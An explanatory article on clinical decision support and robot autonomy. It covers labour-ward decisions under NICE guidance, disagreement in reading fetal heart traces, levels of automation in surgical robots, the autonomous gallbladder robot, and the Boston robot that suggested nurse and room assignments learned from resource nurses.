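# Robots and software that advise on patient positioning and delivery, and who decides

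## The decisions at stake on a labour ward and in an operating room

In medicine, a decision support system gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* (Devoe, 2025) dates the first work on such systems in maternity care to the late 1980s, when researchers began to write programs that recognise patterns in an unborn baby's heart rate and alert the staff. Other systems advise on which room a woman should have, which nurse should look after her, how she should lie, or how likely she is to need a caesarean (surgical delivery through the abdomen and womb). The best known is a small robot that suggested rooms and nurses to the staff of a Boston labour ward in 2016.

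All of this advice concerns decisions that people on the ward already make. The following account describes a woman having her first baby in an English hospital. Her labour is ordinary, and it shows what those decisions are and who makes them.

### From admission to birth

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, divides labour into three stages in its *Recommendations* on care in labour. In the first stage, the cervix (the neck of the womb) opens. NICE calls this stage latent until the cervix is 4 cm open, and established from 4 cm once contractions are regular. The established first stage lasts 8 hours on average in a first labour and rarely more than 18; in later labours it lasts 5 hours on average. The second stage runs from full opening to the birth, and the third from the birth to the delivery of the placenta.

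The woman phones the maternity unit, and a midwife decides whether she needs to come in. When she arrives, a midwife takes her pulse, blood pressure and temperature, feels how the baby lies, listens to its heart and, if labour seems established, offers an internal examination. The midwife then decides who should lead the care. If all is well, midwives keep the lead. NICE recommends a transfer to an obstetrician, a doctor who specialises in pregnancy and birth, if there is a single systolic blood pressure reading of 160, a temperature of 38°C, fresh bleeding or a baby that does not lie head-down. The woman can also ask for the transfer herself, and she can decline anything staff offer.

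In established labour, a midwife stays with the woman, reassesses the risks every hour and offers an internal examination every four hours. If the cervix opens by less than 2 cm in four hours, the midwife suspects delay. She examines the woman again two hours later and diagnoses delay if the cervix has opened by less than 1 cm more. If the woman agrees, the midwife may then break the waters, which shortens labour by about an hour. If there is no progress after another two hours, the obstetrician takes over the lead, examines the woman and considers oxytocin, a drug that makes contractions stronger and more frequent. Under NICE guidance, the woman decides whether to start, stop or restart the drug. Before the oxytocin begins, staff also offer her an epidural (pain relief through a fine tube in the back). This requires an anaesthetist, who returns if she is still in pain half an hour after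 a dose. If the cervix opens by less than 2 cm after four hours of regular contractions on oxytocin, the obstetrician considers whether to advise a caesarean.

Most first babies arrive within three hours of the start of active pushing. If birth is not close after two hours, the midwife calls for a senior review and a decision on where and how the baby should be born. If the birth has to happen quickly, the options are forceps, a suction cup or a caesarean. The team weighs the urgency, how far the head has come down, how long a transfer would take, the anaesthetic and the woman's preference, and records the time of the decision. For a caesarean, the obstetrician recommends and performs the operation, the anaesthetist chooses and gives the anaesthetic, and the woman consents or refuses. Her choices narrow as labour goes on. If she turns down forceps, the head may already be too low for a caesarean.

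NICE gives rates for low-risk women who plan to give birth in an obstetric unit. Of every 1,000 having a first baby, 688 give birth without instruments or surgery, 191 with forceps or suction, and 121 by unplanned caesarean. Among women who have given birth before, only 35 in 1,000 have an unplanned caesarean. (These figures rest largely on an English study from 2011, so current rates may well differ.)

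### The heart trace and its readers

A slow labour can lead to an unplanned caesarean, and so can a worrying cardiotocograph (CTG), a continuous record of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. One sensor on her abdomen detects the heartbeat by ultrasound, another detects the contractions, and the monitor plots both against time. Staff use the CTG to spot a baby running short of oxygen in time to act. In its guidance on fetal monitoring, NICE reserves continuous CTG for women with risk factors, including confirmed delay, an epidural and oxytocin, so the woman in the example would by now be monitored this way. For a low-risk woman, the midwife listens to the baby's heart at intervals instead.

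Under NICE's scheme, the reader grades four features white, amber or red: contraction frequency, baseline heart rate, variability and decelerations. The baseline is the average heart rate over ten stable minutes, normally 110 to 160 beats a minute. Variability is the small oscillation around that baseline, normally 5 to 25 beats. A deceleration is a drop of more than 15 beats that lasts at least 15 seconds. O'Sullivan, Considine and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges of Developing Robust AI for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* that a drop indicates a lack of oxygen if it comes more than 20 seconds after a contraction, but not if it coincides with one. NICE still revises the grading rules, and its *Update information* (2022) includes a November 2025 amendment that makes these late decelerations a red feature however long they last.

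When the grades worsen, staff look for a cause they can remove, such as contractions that come too fast. They also call an obstetrician or senior midwife. If variability stays below 5 beats for more than 30 minutes in a labour with other risk factors, NICE asks them to consider speeding up the birth. Before the cervix is fully open, in practice this means a caesarean.

So a good deal hangs on the reading, and readers disagree. Researchers usually measure this with kappa, which strips out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

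κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave six midwives in Parma the last hour of 100 traces and asked them to classify each as normal, suspicious or pathological. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two readers would agree on half of all traces by chance and actually agree on three quarters, kappa is 0.5. The midwives' overall kappa was 0.35. It was 0.50 for the normal category and 0.25 for the suspicious one, where a second opinion would be most useful. The three junior midwives agreed with one another far more (0.55) than the three seniors did (0.18), perhaps because juniors keep closer to the written rules. All 100 traces came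 from labours that ended in a caesarean or an instrumental birth, so the set probably held more hard cases than a normal week on the ward.

Clinicians interpret CTGs differently partly because of the guidelines they use. Lukhele, Mulaudzi and Gundo (2025), in *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, count between 13 and 17 guidelines worldwide. Their review includes a 2016 experiment by Santo and colleagues, in which 27 clinicians read 151 traces under three of these guidelines. Kappa for the overall verdict was 0.37 under the international guidelines, 0.33 under NICE's and 0.15 under the American ones. Raw agreement was highest under the American guidelines, at 73%, probably because they place most traces in one broad category, so readers would often agree by chance. The review also covers an Irish experiment in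 which 28 midwives read three traces twice, two hours apart. They changed their verdict in 29% of the readings of the suspicious trace and 18% of those of the normal one.

Combining the features of a trace into an overall assessment seems to add disagreement. Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues (2025), in *Interobserver agreement*, found that six clinicians agreed better on individual features of 84 traces than on the overall assessment. In Parma this held for the baseline and for decelerations, but not for variability, where kappa was only 0.20.

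Clinicians can also agree on a reading and be wrong. Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale analysis of interobserver agreement and reliability in cardiotocography interpretation during labor*, asked 120 clinicians to predict from the trace whether the baby's blood would be acidic at birth (a pH below 7.15), which is a sign of oxygen shortage. Half the babies met that threshold, so guessing at random would score 50%, and the clinicians scored 58%. They were right in 80% of the worst cases, where the pH was below 6.98, but did no better than chance in the borderline range. They had much less clinical information than staff at a bedside would, so the result reflects the limits of the trace more than the clinicians' ability.

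Most errors of this kind are false alarms. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a finding that 60% of babies whose traces showed changes such as late decelerations were not acidotic at birth. They also report that, in 13 pooled trials with 37,000 women, continuous CTG halved the rate of seizures in newborns compared with listening at intervals. The largest of those trials, in Dublin, found no difference in deaths or cerebral palsy. Neri and colleagues report from the same body of evidence that CTG is associated with more caesareans and instrumental births. Some of those operations must be on mothers whose babies would have been fine without them. NICE therefore tells staff that heart-rate monitoring is "not a standalone diagnostic tool" and has a second clinician review each hourly assessment in person.

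Anyone who builds software to read the trace has to choose between training it on experts' labels and training it on babies' blood results. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that in a public Czech database of 552 recordings, 44 babies had a blood pH below 7.05, yet three experts labelled 115 of the traces pathological and another 275 suspect. Software trained on one will give different advice about the same woman than software trained on the other.

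### The resource nurse

The midwife and the obstetrician attend to one woman at a time, but somebody also has to coordinate the whole ward. In an English unit, a coordinating midwife does some of this and alerts the obstetric, anaesthetic and neonatal staff when a woman is on her way. In the Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, this is the job of the resource nurse, who is in charge of rooms, beds and staff assignments. *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the job in detail.

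She manages about 10 nurses, 20 patients and 20 rooms. She decides which nurse looks after which patient, and whether each patient goes to a labour room, an operating room, a recovery bed or a ward for care before or after birth. She also assigns the scrub technicians who assist at operations, calls in extra nurses, and takes patients herself when the floor is too busy. She works from a whiteboard that staff fill in by hand.

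The nurse who assigns staff and rooms has to work within several constraints. A nurse can usually care for two patients, but only for one when that patient is pushing or in the operating room. Each room takes one patient at a time. The stages of labour come in a fixed order, but she cannot control when a woman will pass from one to the next, so a plan that worked at noon may fail twenty minutes later. Giving each of 20 patients one of 10 nurses, at a single moment and with no limit on workload, already allows 10 to the power of 20 combinations. Gombolay and colleagues add rooms and a 12-hour horizon and put the worst case above 2 to the power of 1,000,000. (MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor* printed this as "21,000,000", evidently because the superscript was lost.) No computer can search through that many plans in time to be useful, and neither can a nurse, who relies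 on experience instead.

Her decisions also affect treatment. When the floor is too busy, she can bring forward, delay or cancel a scheduled caesarean or induction (a labour that staff start artificially), and she can ask for more active management of a woman already in labour. She does not decide whether a woman needs a caesarean.

### Two ambiguous phrases

"Positioning a patient" can mean choosing her room, bed or ward, which is the resource nurse's job on the Boston floor. It can also mean deciding how she lies, sits or is tilted in labour, in bed or on an operating table. In labour, the woman mostly chooses her position. NICE asks midwives to help her into whatever position she finds comfortable except flat on her back, because lying flat can lower her blood pressure and may reduce blood flow to the placenta. If she has an epidural, lying on her side may make a birth without instruments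 more likely. On the operating table she has little say, and the surgical team and the anaesthetist position her together.

"Advising on delivery" is even more ambiguous, since it can refer to who staffs an operation or to whether anyone should operate. According to the MIT News article, the Boston system suggests "who should do C-sections", which a hurried reader could take as advice to surgeons about whether to operate. In Gombolay and colleagues' experiment, the advice was about which nurse should care for which patient and which room the patient should have. A system that advises an obstetrician to perform a caesarean needs quite different evidence, because its advice depends on a prediction of what will happen to the mother and baby with and without the operation.

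### What the advice looks like, and what a bad suggestion costs

Some systems give the clinician a number. One program that O'Sullivan and colleagues review scores three aspects of the heart trace from 0 to 6, for a total out of 18. The Fetal Reserve Index, which Devoe is helping to develop, combines the trace with the mother's risk factors in a score that starts at 1.0 and falls as risks accumulate. It updates every 20 minutes and turns red below 0.25. Other systems issue an alert. INFANT applies more than 400 rules to the trace, colours abnormal patterns by severity and warns the staff, but recommends no action. The Boston software ranked the possible assignments and recommended the best one. The robot spoke the recommendation aloud, and a screen showed the same words with buttons to accept or reject it. These systems leave the clinician with different shares of the decision, which engineers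 describe as levels of automation.

In ordinary scheduling, a bad suggestion wastes some time and somebody can usually correct it, but mistakes are harder to correct on a labour ward. If a nurse takes on a second patient on a machine's advice just as her first begins to push, one of the two women goes without the attention she needs, and the resource nurse may be too busy to notice. Advice about surgery puts both mother and baby at risk, and their interests can conflict. A needless caesarean exposes the mother to an operation she didn't need, while a late one can leave the baby with permanent brain damage. Hypoxic ischaemic encephalopathy, the disturbance of a newborn's brain that follows a shortage of oxygen, occurs in 1 to 3 births per 1,000 in rich countries by O'Sullivan and colleagues' figures, so staff on any one ward see few cases that could show them a system is giving bad advice.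 Harm at birth is also expensive. In England in 2019/20, obstetric cases made up 9% of clinical negligence claims but accounted for half of the £2.3 billion that the health service paid out.

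## The difference between advising and acting

Some machines suggest a room for a patient, and others cut bone while a surgeon watches. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, for remotely controlled undersea equipment. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated it in the form most researchers now use. Here are the scale's ten levels, applied to choosing who should look after a new patient, a decision a resource nurse makes many times a shift.

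| Level | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists every nurse on the floor |
| 3 | Lists the few nurses who could take another patient |
| 4 | Suggests one nurse |
| 5 | Suggests one nurse and enters the assignment if the resource nurse approves |
| 6 | Suggests one nurse and enters the assignment unless the resource nurse objects within a set time |
| 7 | Enters the assignment, then informs the resource nurse |
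| 8 | Enters the assignment and informs her only if she asks |
| 9 | Enters the assignment and informs her only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Enters the assignment and takes no account of her |

Up to level 4, the computer changes nothing on the ward. At level 5, it makes a change only if a person approves. From level 6 upwards, it goes ahead even if nobody responds.

Gombolay and colleagues wanted their Boston robot to work at levels 4 to 6. A hospital robot that waits for orders adds to the resource nurse's workload, because she has to schedule its tasks as well as everyone else's. A robot that acts alone may make bad decisions that nobody checks. It also makes its supervisor worse at her job, since people who only watch a machine tend to lose track of the situation. The researchers therefore preferred a system that makes suggestions for a human supervisor to accept or modify.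 This fits levels 4 and 5, but at level 6 a suggestion takes effect unless someone stops it. The system they tested waited for an answer to each suggestion, so it was below level 6.

The ten levels cover only the choice of an action. Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let each stage have its own level. INFANT, the program that colours abnormal heart traces and warns the staff, automates much of the analysis and none of the choice. Sheridan wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Critics add that a single scale from human to machine control wrongly implies that one can gain control only if the other loses it. For example, a robot arm that holds a camera steady can give a surgeon more control over her instruments.

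### A scale for surgical robots

In 2017, Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy for medical robots, similar to the one for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the machine does | What the surgeon does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no autonomy | Copies the surgeon's hand movements | Makes every decision and movement | The da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control from a console |
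| 1: robot assistance | Steadies or limits a movement | Keeps continuous control of the tool | An arm that resists when the surgeon pushes a saw past an agreed boundary |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs one task by itself | Defines the task, starts it and watches | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Approves or changes the plan, then watches | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for a knee or hip implant |
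| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions during the operation | Supervises and can take over | None in the US survey described below |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

At level 3 the same machine both advises and acts. The software proposes a plan, the surgeon approves it and the robot carries it out, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Experts disagree about where existing machines fall on the autonomy scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, used a version of the scale that starts at 1, so their survey lists the da Vinci at level 1. They placed the bone-milling robot at level 3, while *Surgery 4.0* puts such robots at level 4, along with laser eye surgery.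 In that surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence.

This disagreement seems to be about what the number should measure. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues distinguish automatic from autonomous behaviour, which helps here. The eye laser is highly automatic, because no one guides the beam by hand, but the surgeon has already decided what it will do. A high grade reasonably reflects how much the laser does unaided, but it would mislead anyone who took it to show who decides.

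### Remote control and guidance

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains that an international technical report on medical electrical equipment splits autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

With a teleoperated robot such as the da Vinci, the surgeon performs three of the four functions. She sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms reproduce her movements inside the patient. The robot only executes and never proposes where to cut, so she has no advice to accept or reject. Since 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", to stress that the surgeon is in control.

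A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing the gallbladders of two live pigs while a human surgeon controlled them from a console, for 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second. The robots gave the surgeon no more advice than a da Vinci surgical robot does.

With guidance software, the machine generates an option and the surgeon carries it out, which is the reverse of teleoperation. The software may mark tissue on the live video as safe or dangerous to cut, or plan where the instruments should enter the body. One robot in Lee and colleagues' survey, the Senhance, comes with software that identifies anatomical structures and safety hazards on the surgeon's screen. Such a label is advice even though it contains no instruction, because a surgeon who sees a duct marked as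 a hazard will cut somewhere else. If the software has marked the wrong structure, she may cut the duct.

The iSR'obot Mona Lisa, a prostate biopsy robot in the same survey, both advises and acts. Its software proposes which points to sample, and the doctor can change the plan. The robot then automatically moves the needle guide and needle stopper into position. A single grade for the whole device, in this case level 3, doesn't distinguish the advice from the action.

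Robots that control the camera are harder to classify as advising or acting. In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot arm held the camera during an operation on a live pig and followed the instruments as a surgeon worked them by hand. The surgeon could also steer the camera herself with a handle. The arm didn't make recommendations or cut tissue, but it controlled what the surgeon could see, and a poor view can lead to a poor decision just as poor advice can.

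### What hospitals can buy

Almost all the surgical robots that American hospitals can buy leave the decisions and the movements to the surgeon. Lee and colleagues searched the FDA's databases in December 2023 and found 49 robots cleared since 2015 among 37,981 records. They graded 42 of them (86%) at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at levels 4 or 5. The level 3 robots were the bone-milling robot, the biopsy robot and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants.

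Only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3, had clinical testing data. One researcher did the screening alone, and other experts would have graded some of the robots differently. But the main result would hold even if many grades changed, because so many of the robots do nothing without the surgeon's continuous control.

There doesn't seem to be a newer count. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still gives the same percentages. It describes the level 3 robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue, but none of the three that Lee and colleagues identified sutures. The count is almost three years old, and the FDA has continued to clear devices. In Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025), the roboticist Axel Krieger mentioned a recently approved system whose camera follows the operation by itself.

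### The gallbladder experiment

Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University has come closest to a robot that decides as it operates. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that their robot carried out part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig organs without human intervention. It clipped and cut the bile duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. In a full removal, a surgeon also exposes the duct and artery beforehand and frees the gallbladder from the liver afterwards.

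*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides this part of the operation into 17 tasks. The robot first grips the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on one tube and cuts between them, returning to a starting position after each clip and after the cut. It repeats these eight tasks on the other tube.

The robot was a research version of the da Vinci, with two neural networks in place of the surgeon at the console. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the work, the first network processes the five latest camera images every three seconds and issues an instruction in plain English, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The second network converts the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

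Both networks learned by imitation, from more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. According to Hansen and colleagues, two research assistants with no clinical background gave the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. Krieger, however, told Science Friday that the method involved watching expert surgeons. The assistants also recorded recoveries, in which they deliberately put an instrument in a bad position and then showed how to get out of it.

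Recovering from mistakes matters because small risks add up over a long operation, as the researchers note on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025). If each of the 17 tasks independently succeeded 99% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 84% of the time (0.99^17). A robot that notices a missed grip and tries again can succeed much more often.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs and, according to ZME Science, corrected itself about six times per operation. The first network identified the right next task 97% of the time and correctly detected whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. In a small comparison with one surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took nearly 41% longer. Krieger said the team ran the robot slowly so that someone could step in.

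Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but the sample is small. A robot that failed one operation in five would still complete eight in a row about one time in six. People also loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the organs lay outside the body, so there was no bleeding and no movement from breathing. For the training data, people exposed both tubes beforehand and left out about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the team chose the eight test organs in the same way, the robot wasn't tested on the cases where a surgeon's judgement matters most.

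### Live animals and people

Krieger said his group's next step was live pigs. A group in Seoul has since used a robot for a different operation, appendix removal, on live rabbits. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*) fixed small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits. They used the recordings to train software that controls two robot arms. When they tried the software on four more rabbits, it completed the operation in three.

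The surgeon decided when the robot should move from one phase of the operation to the next. The group had built software to recognise the phases from the video, but it failed with the camera they used in the live animals. They do not claim full autonomy. They also allowed the electric current that cuts the tissue to flow only when five conditions were met, including two requests in a row from the software, closed jaws on the cutting instrument and an interlock under the operator's control.

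The gallbladder robot chose its own steps on dead tissue, and the rabbit robot cut living tissue while a surgeon chose the steps. Neither robot chose its own steps on living tissue. Yee and colleagues also found that training the software on rabbit cadavers first did not change any of its decisions in the live animals. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from removed organs to living patients.

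Yee and colleagues cite two robots that operated on live animals before the rabbit operations. One stitched tubular tissue, guided by markers on the tissue. The other learned in simulation, then held back tissue, picked up gauze and placed clips.

Machines have cut bone and reshaped corneas in patients for years, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. The January 2026 thoracic surgery review reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in human patients. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (September 2026) describes autonomous surgery as still largely confined to academic research. Krieger expects robots to handle functions such as suction and holding tissue autonomously within a few years, and whole procedures much later. Even then, he wants a surgeon to supervise.

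No published report appears to describe a robot performing a caesarean, either by itself or under a surgeon's remote control, though someone may have tried it without publishing. Surgeons have already used robots to transplant wombs and, by remote control, to remove one. One likely obstacle to a robotic caesarean is that surgical robots mostly work through small openings, and a baby needs a large one.

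### Cases near the boundary

Decision support leaves the action to a person, so a useful way to classify a system is by what happens if nobody responds. The system has advised if nothing happens to the patient or her care, and has acted if something does, even if someone had the chance to stop it.

A system that assigns a nurse to a patient unless the resource nurse objects within ten seconds is at level 6, and by this test it is acting. Ten seconds is plenty of time to read one line and press a button, so the veto gives her as much control as a request for approval while she is looking at the screen. But suppose one suggestion in 20 is bad, and she misses one prompt in ten because she is busy with something else. If the system needs her approval, it does nothing when she misses a prompt. If it treats her silence as consent, one suggestion in 200 becomes a bad assignment that nobody has checked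 (assuming that bad suggestions are no more common when she is busy).

The approval rule also has a drawback, because with the same numbers nearly one suggestion in ten is a good one that never takes effect. A veto is therefore better where delay does more harm than a mistake, and worse where a mistake is hard to undo. Yee and colleagues were cautious with their cutting current, which cannot flow without the operator's interlock.

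A single suggestion is still advice, because nothing happens until someone accepts it. But the more options there are, the more of the decision it takes over. If a program recommends a caesarean now, the obstetrician knows that the main alternative is to wait, and she can compare the two. If a program recommends one way of distributing 20 patients among 10 nurses, the resource nurse sees none of the other possibilities and has to work out a better one herself if she rejects it. She may well do so on a quiet shift, but on a busy one the program has in effect made the choice, even though she has the authority to decide. Showing a second-best option would give her something to compare, but also more to read.

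An alert about a baby's heart trace might stay on the screen until staff answer it. This takes up their time but leaves the treatment decision to them, as long as "no action needed" is one of the answers and is as easy to give as any other. If staff have to write a justification to dismiss the alert but can accept its recommendation with one click, the design favours accepting it. If the system pages the obstetrician after two minutes without an answer, it has acted. Calling a doctor is a small and usually safe action, so a hospital might reasonably automate it while leaving the decision to operate to the obstetrician and the woman.

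## Advice learned by imitating experts: the labour-ward robot

The Boston robot suggested one nurse and one room at a time, then waited for an answer. Its suggestions came from software that imitates resource nurses. A computer can't work out the best plan for the ward, because there are too many plans to search and nobody can say exactly what makes one plan better than another. Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016) first presented the system at a robotics conference in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, and Gombolay and colleagues extended the work in 2018.

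### Why a computer can't work out the best plan

A scheduling problem has decisions to make, constraints that any plan must meet, and an objective, which is the quantity that the best plan makes as small (or as large) as possible. On the labour ward, most of the decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a particular nurse looks after a particular patient at a particular time. In outline, Gombolay and colleagues state the problem like this:

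minimise f(nurse assignments, room assignments, effort, start and finish times)

The constraints are those the resource nurse already works under, such as the limited number of nurses and rooms and the fixed order of the stages of labour. Each stage also has a minimum and maximum length, and may have a deadline. These lengths are uncertain because they depend on how far the cervix has opened, how many children the woman has had, whether her waters have broken and much else.

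The Boston ward has far too many possible plans for a computer to check them all. The standard exact method, branch and bound, fixes the choices one by one and discards a whole group of plans once it can prove that none of them beats the best plan found so far. This avoids much of the work, but it is still too slow to give a resource nurse an answer while she waits.

Branch and bound also requires a known objective function, and on the labour ward that function, f, is unknown. A resource nurse presumably wants short waits, a fair workload and a spare operating room for emergencies, but it is unclear how long one woman should wait to keep that room free. Experts can usually name the factors they consider but find it much harder to describe how they combine them. Researchers don't know much more than the nurses do. *Work Systems Analysis of Emergency Nurse Patient Flow Management* describes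 similar work in emergency departments as "poorly understood".

One option is to ask people what they want. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) describes PTIME, a meeting-scheduling assistant. Its developers gave office workers long questionnaires about their preferences and turned the answers into an objective. After about ten years of development, users accepted only 60% of its suggestions. Another option is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective from what experts do. The classical version must solve the planning problem repeatedly as it learns, so it has the same difficulty with large problems.

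Apprenticeship scheduling learns, without using an objective, to predict an expert's next choice by comparing each choice she made with the options she passed over.

### From nurses' choices to a recommendation

The software describes every possible assignment (one patient, one nurse, one room) with a set of numbers called features. In the Boston system, these cover the type of patient (scheduled caesarean, scheduled induction or unplanned), the type of bed, whether it is occupied, and how many patients the nurse has in each possible nursing role.

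Here is an invented example with three features. A woman arrives for an induction, and the resource nurse could make any of three assignments.

| Candidate | Patients the nurse already has | Patients she covers for a colleague | Labour room (1) or triage bed (0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, room 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Beth, room 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Carol, triage bed 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The resource nurse chooses Alice and room 4. The software subtracts the features of each rejected candidate from those of the chosen one and labels the result 1. It then reverses the subtraction and labels that result 0.

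| Comparison | Patients | Covering | Labour room | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice minus Beth | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice minus Carol | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Beth minus Alice | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol minus Alice | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

There is no row for Beth and Carol, because the nurse's choice doesn't show which of those two she would have preferred.

These four rows fit several explanations. Perhaps the nurse wanted someone with no patients, or just likes working with Alice. With thousands of decisions, a computer can build a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the numbers chosen to separate the 1s from the 0s as well as possible. Suppose the tree gives these rules: prefer the nurse with fewer patients; if they are equal, prefer a labour room to a triage bed; if that is equal too, prefer the nurse who covers for fewer colleagues' patients.

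Later in the shift, another woman arrives. The software now compares every candidate with every other and counts the wins.

| Candidate | Patients the nurse already has | Patients she covers for a colleague | Labour room (1) or triage bed (0) | Comparisons won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, room 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Beth, triage bed 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carol, room 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

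Alice has as many patients as Beth but comes with a labour room, and she has fewer patients than Carol. Beth also has fewer than Carol. The software therefore recommends Alice and room 6. If f(x, y) is 1 when the tree prefers x to y and 0 when it doesn't, the rule is:

recommended assignment = the x with the largest Σ f(x, y), summed over all other candidates y

This takes very little computing. One patient, 10 nurses and 20 rooms give 200 candidates and at most 39,800 comparisons.

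Carol already has two patients, which is normally the limit. She ranks last because the experts rarely chose a nurse that busy, not because a rule excludes her. The Boston system took its good suggestions directly from the learned ranking. The researchers added hand-written rules about what is possible only to generate suggestions that were deliberately bad but still feasible. So the system was unlikely to suggest putting a patient in an occupied room, but no rule prevented it.

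Gombolay and colleagues took the idea of paired comparisons from web search, where software learns which of two pages suits a query better. The tree compares only two candidates at a time, so it still works if the ward has 10 nurses one day and 12 the next. Subtracting one candidate's features from the other's cancels anything they have in common, such as the share of nurses who are free, so the general method adds these facts to each comparison without subtracting them. A second classifier learns from the moments when experts did nothing, and decides whether to make the top-ranked assignment now or wait.

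Gombolay and colleagues tested how accurately the method copies an expert by writing a program to act as the expert on artificial scheduling problems, so they knew the rules it followed. A decision tree trained on paired comparisons picked the right task at the right time in 95% of cases, and identified 96% of the moments when it should do nothing. Methods that scored each task separately, or combined the features of all the tasks into one long list, did worse.

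### Seven nurses and a simulated ward

The Boston software learned from seven resource nurses who played a simulation of their own ward. They played for a total of two and a half hours, which simulated 60 hours on the ward, and made just over 3,000 decisions.

The hospital had spent a year developing the simulation as a training tool. Molina, Gombolay and colleagues (2018) used it in *Association Between Labor and Delivery Unit Census and Delays in Patient Management* to study how nurses behave as the ward fills up. They say they didn't use electronic records from the real ward because these often don't show when somebody made a decision or how full the ward was at the time. Observers are expensive, and no one can fill a real ward with patients for an experiment. Gombolay spent more than 120 hours shadowing and interviewing the nurses before he built the simulation, and its main screen copies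 the ward's whiteboard.

Three thousand decisions in two and a half hours is one every three seconds. Either the nurses played very fast, or the count includes moments when they left things as they were, which the method also records. A real resource nurse has more time for most decisions and much more to consider.

The software had only about 3,000 choices to learn from, made by seven people at one hospital. The paired comparisons make the data look bigger. If all 200 combinations of nurse and room had been open every time, those choices would have produced about 1.2 million training pairs, but all the pairs from one choice reflect a single judgement.

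### Three hours on the ward

In the simulation, the software was always given everyone's location, but on the real ward this information was on a whiteboard in several people's handwriting. Gombolay and colleagues ran a pilot on the ward with a Nao, a small humanoid robot whose manufacturer, Aldebaran, helped to fund the research.

The robot photographed the whiteboard with its own camera. Software found the grid lines, cut the picture into cells and passed each cell to one of two neural networks, one for numbers and the other for names. To train the network for names, the researchers turned 28 handwritten alphabets into fonts and generated many samples from them. They also gave the system the names of the doctors and nurses beforehand, and someone had to type in each patient's name when she arrived.

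In a test with 15 names, the software read 83.7% of the samples correctly. The researchers also report an "average accuracy" of 97.8%, which they seem to have calculated by scoring the software separately for each name on whether a sample was that name or not, then averaging the 15 scores. That is a much easier test, because the answer is nearly always no. At 83.7%, the software would misread about three nurses' names on a board with 20 patients, so during the pilot it only proposed entries and a person confirmed them.

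To ask for advice, a user pressed a button on a laptop and spoke. The system recognized a fixed list of question templates, such as "Where should I move the patient in room [#]?" It transcribed the speech, removed the room number or name, and looked for the template that matched the remaining text with the fewest letter changes. If that template called for a room number and the user had given a nurse's name, the system tried the next best match. The scheduling software then ranked only the assignments that would answer the question, and the robot spoke the top-ranked one.

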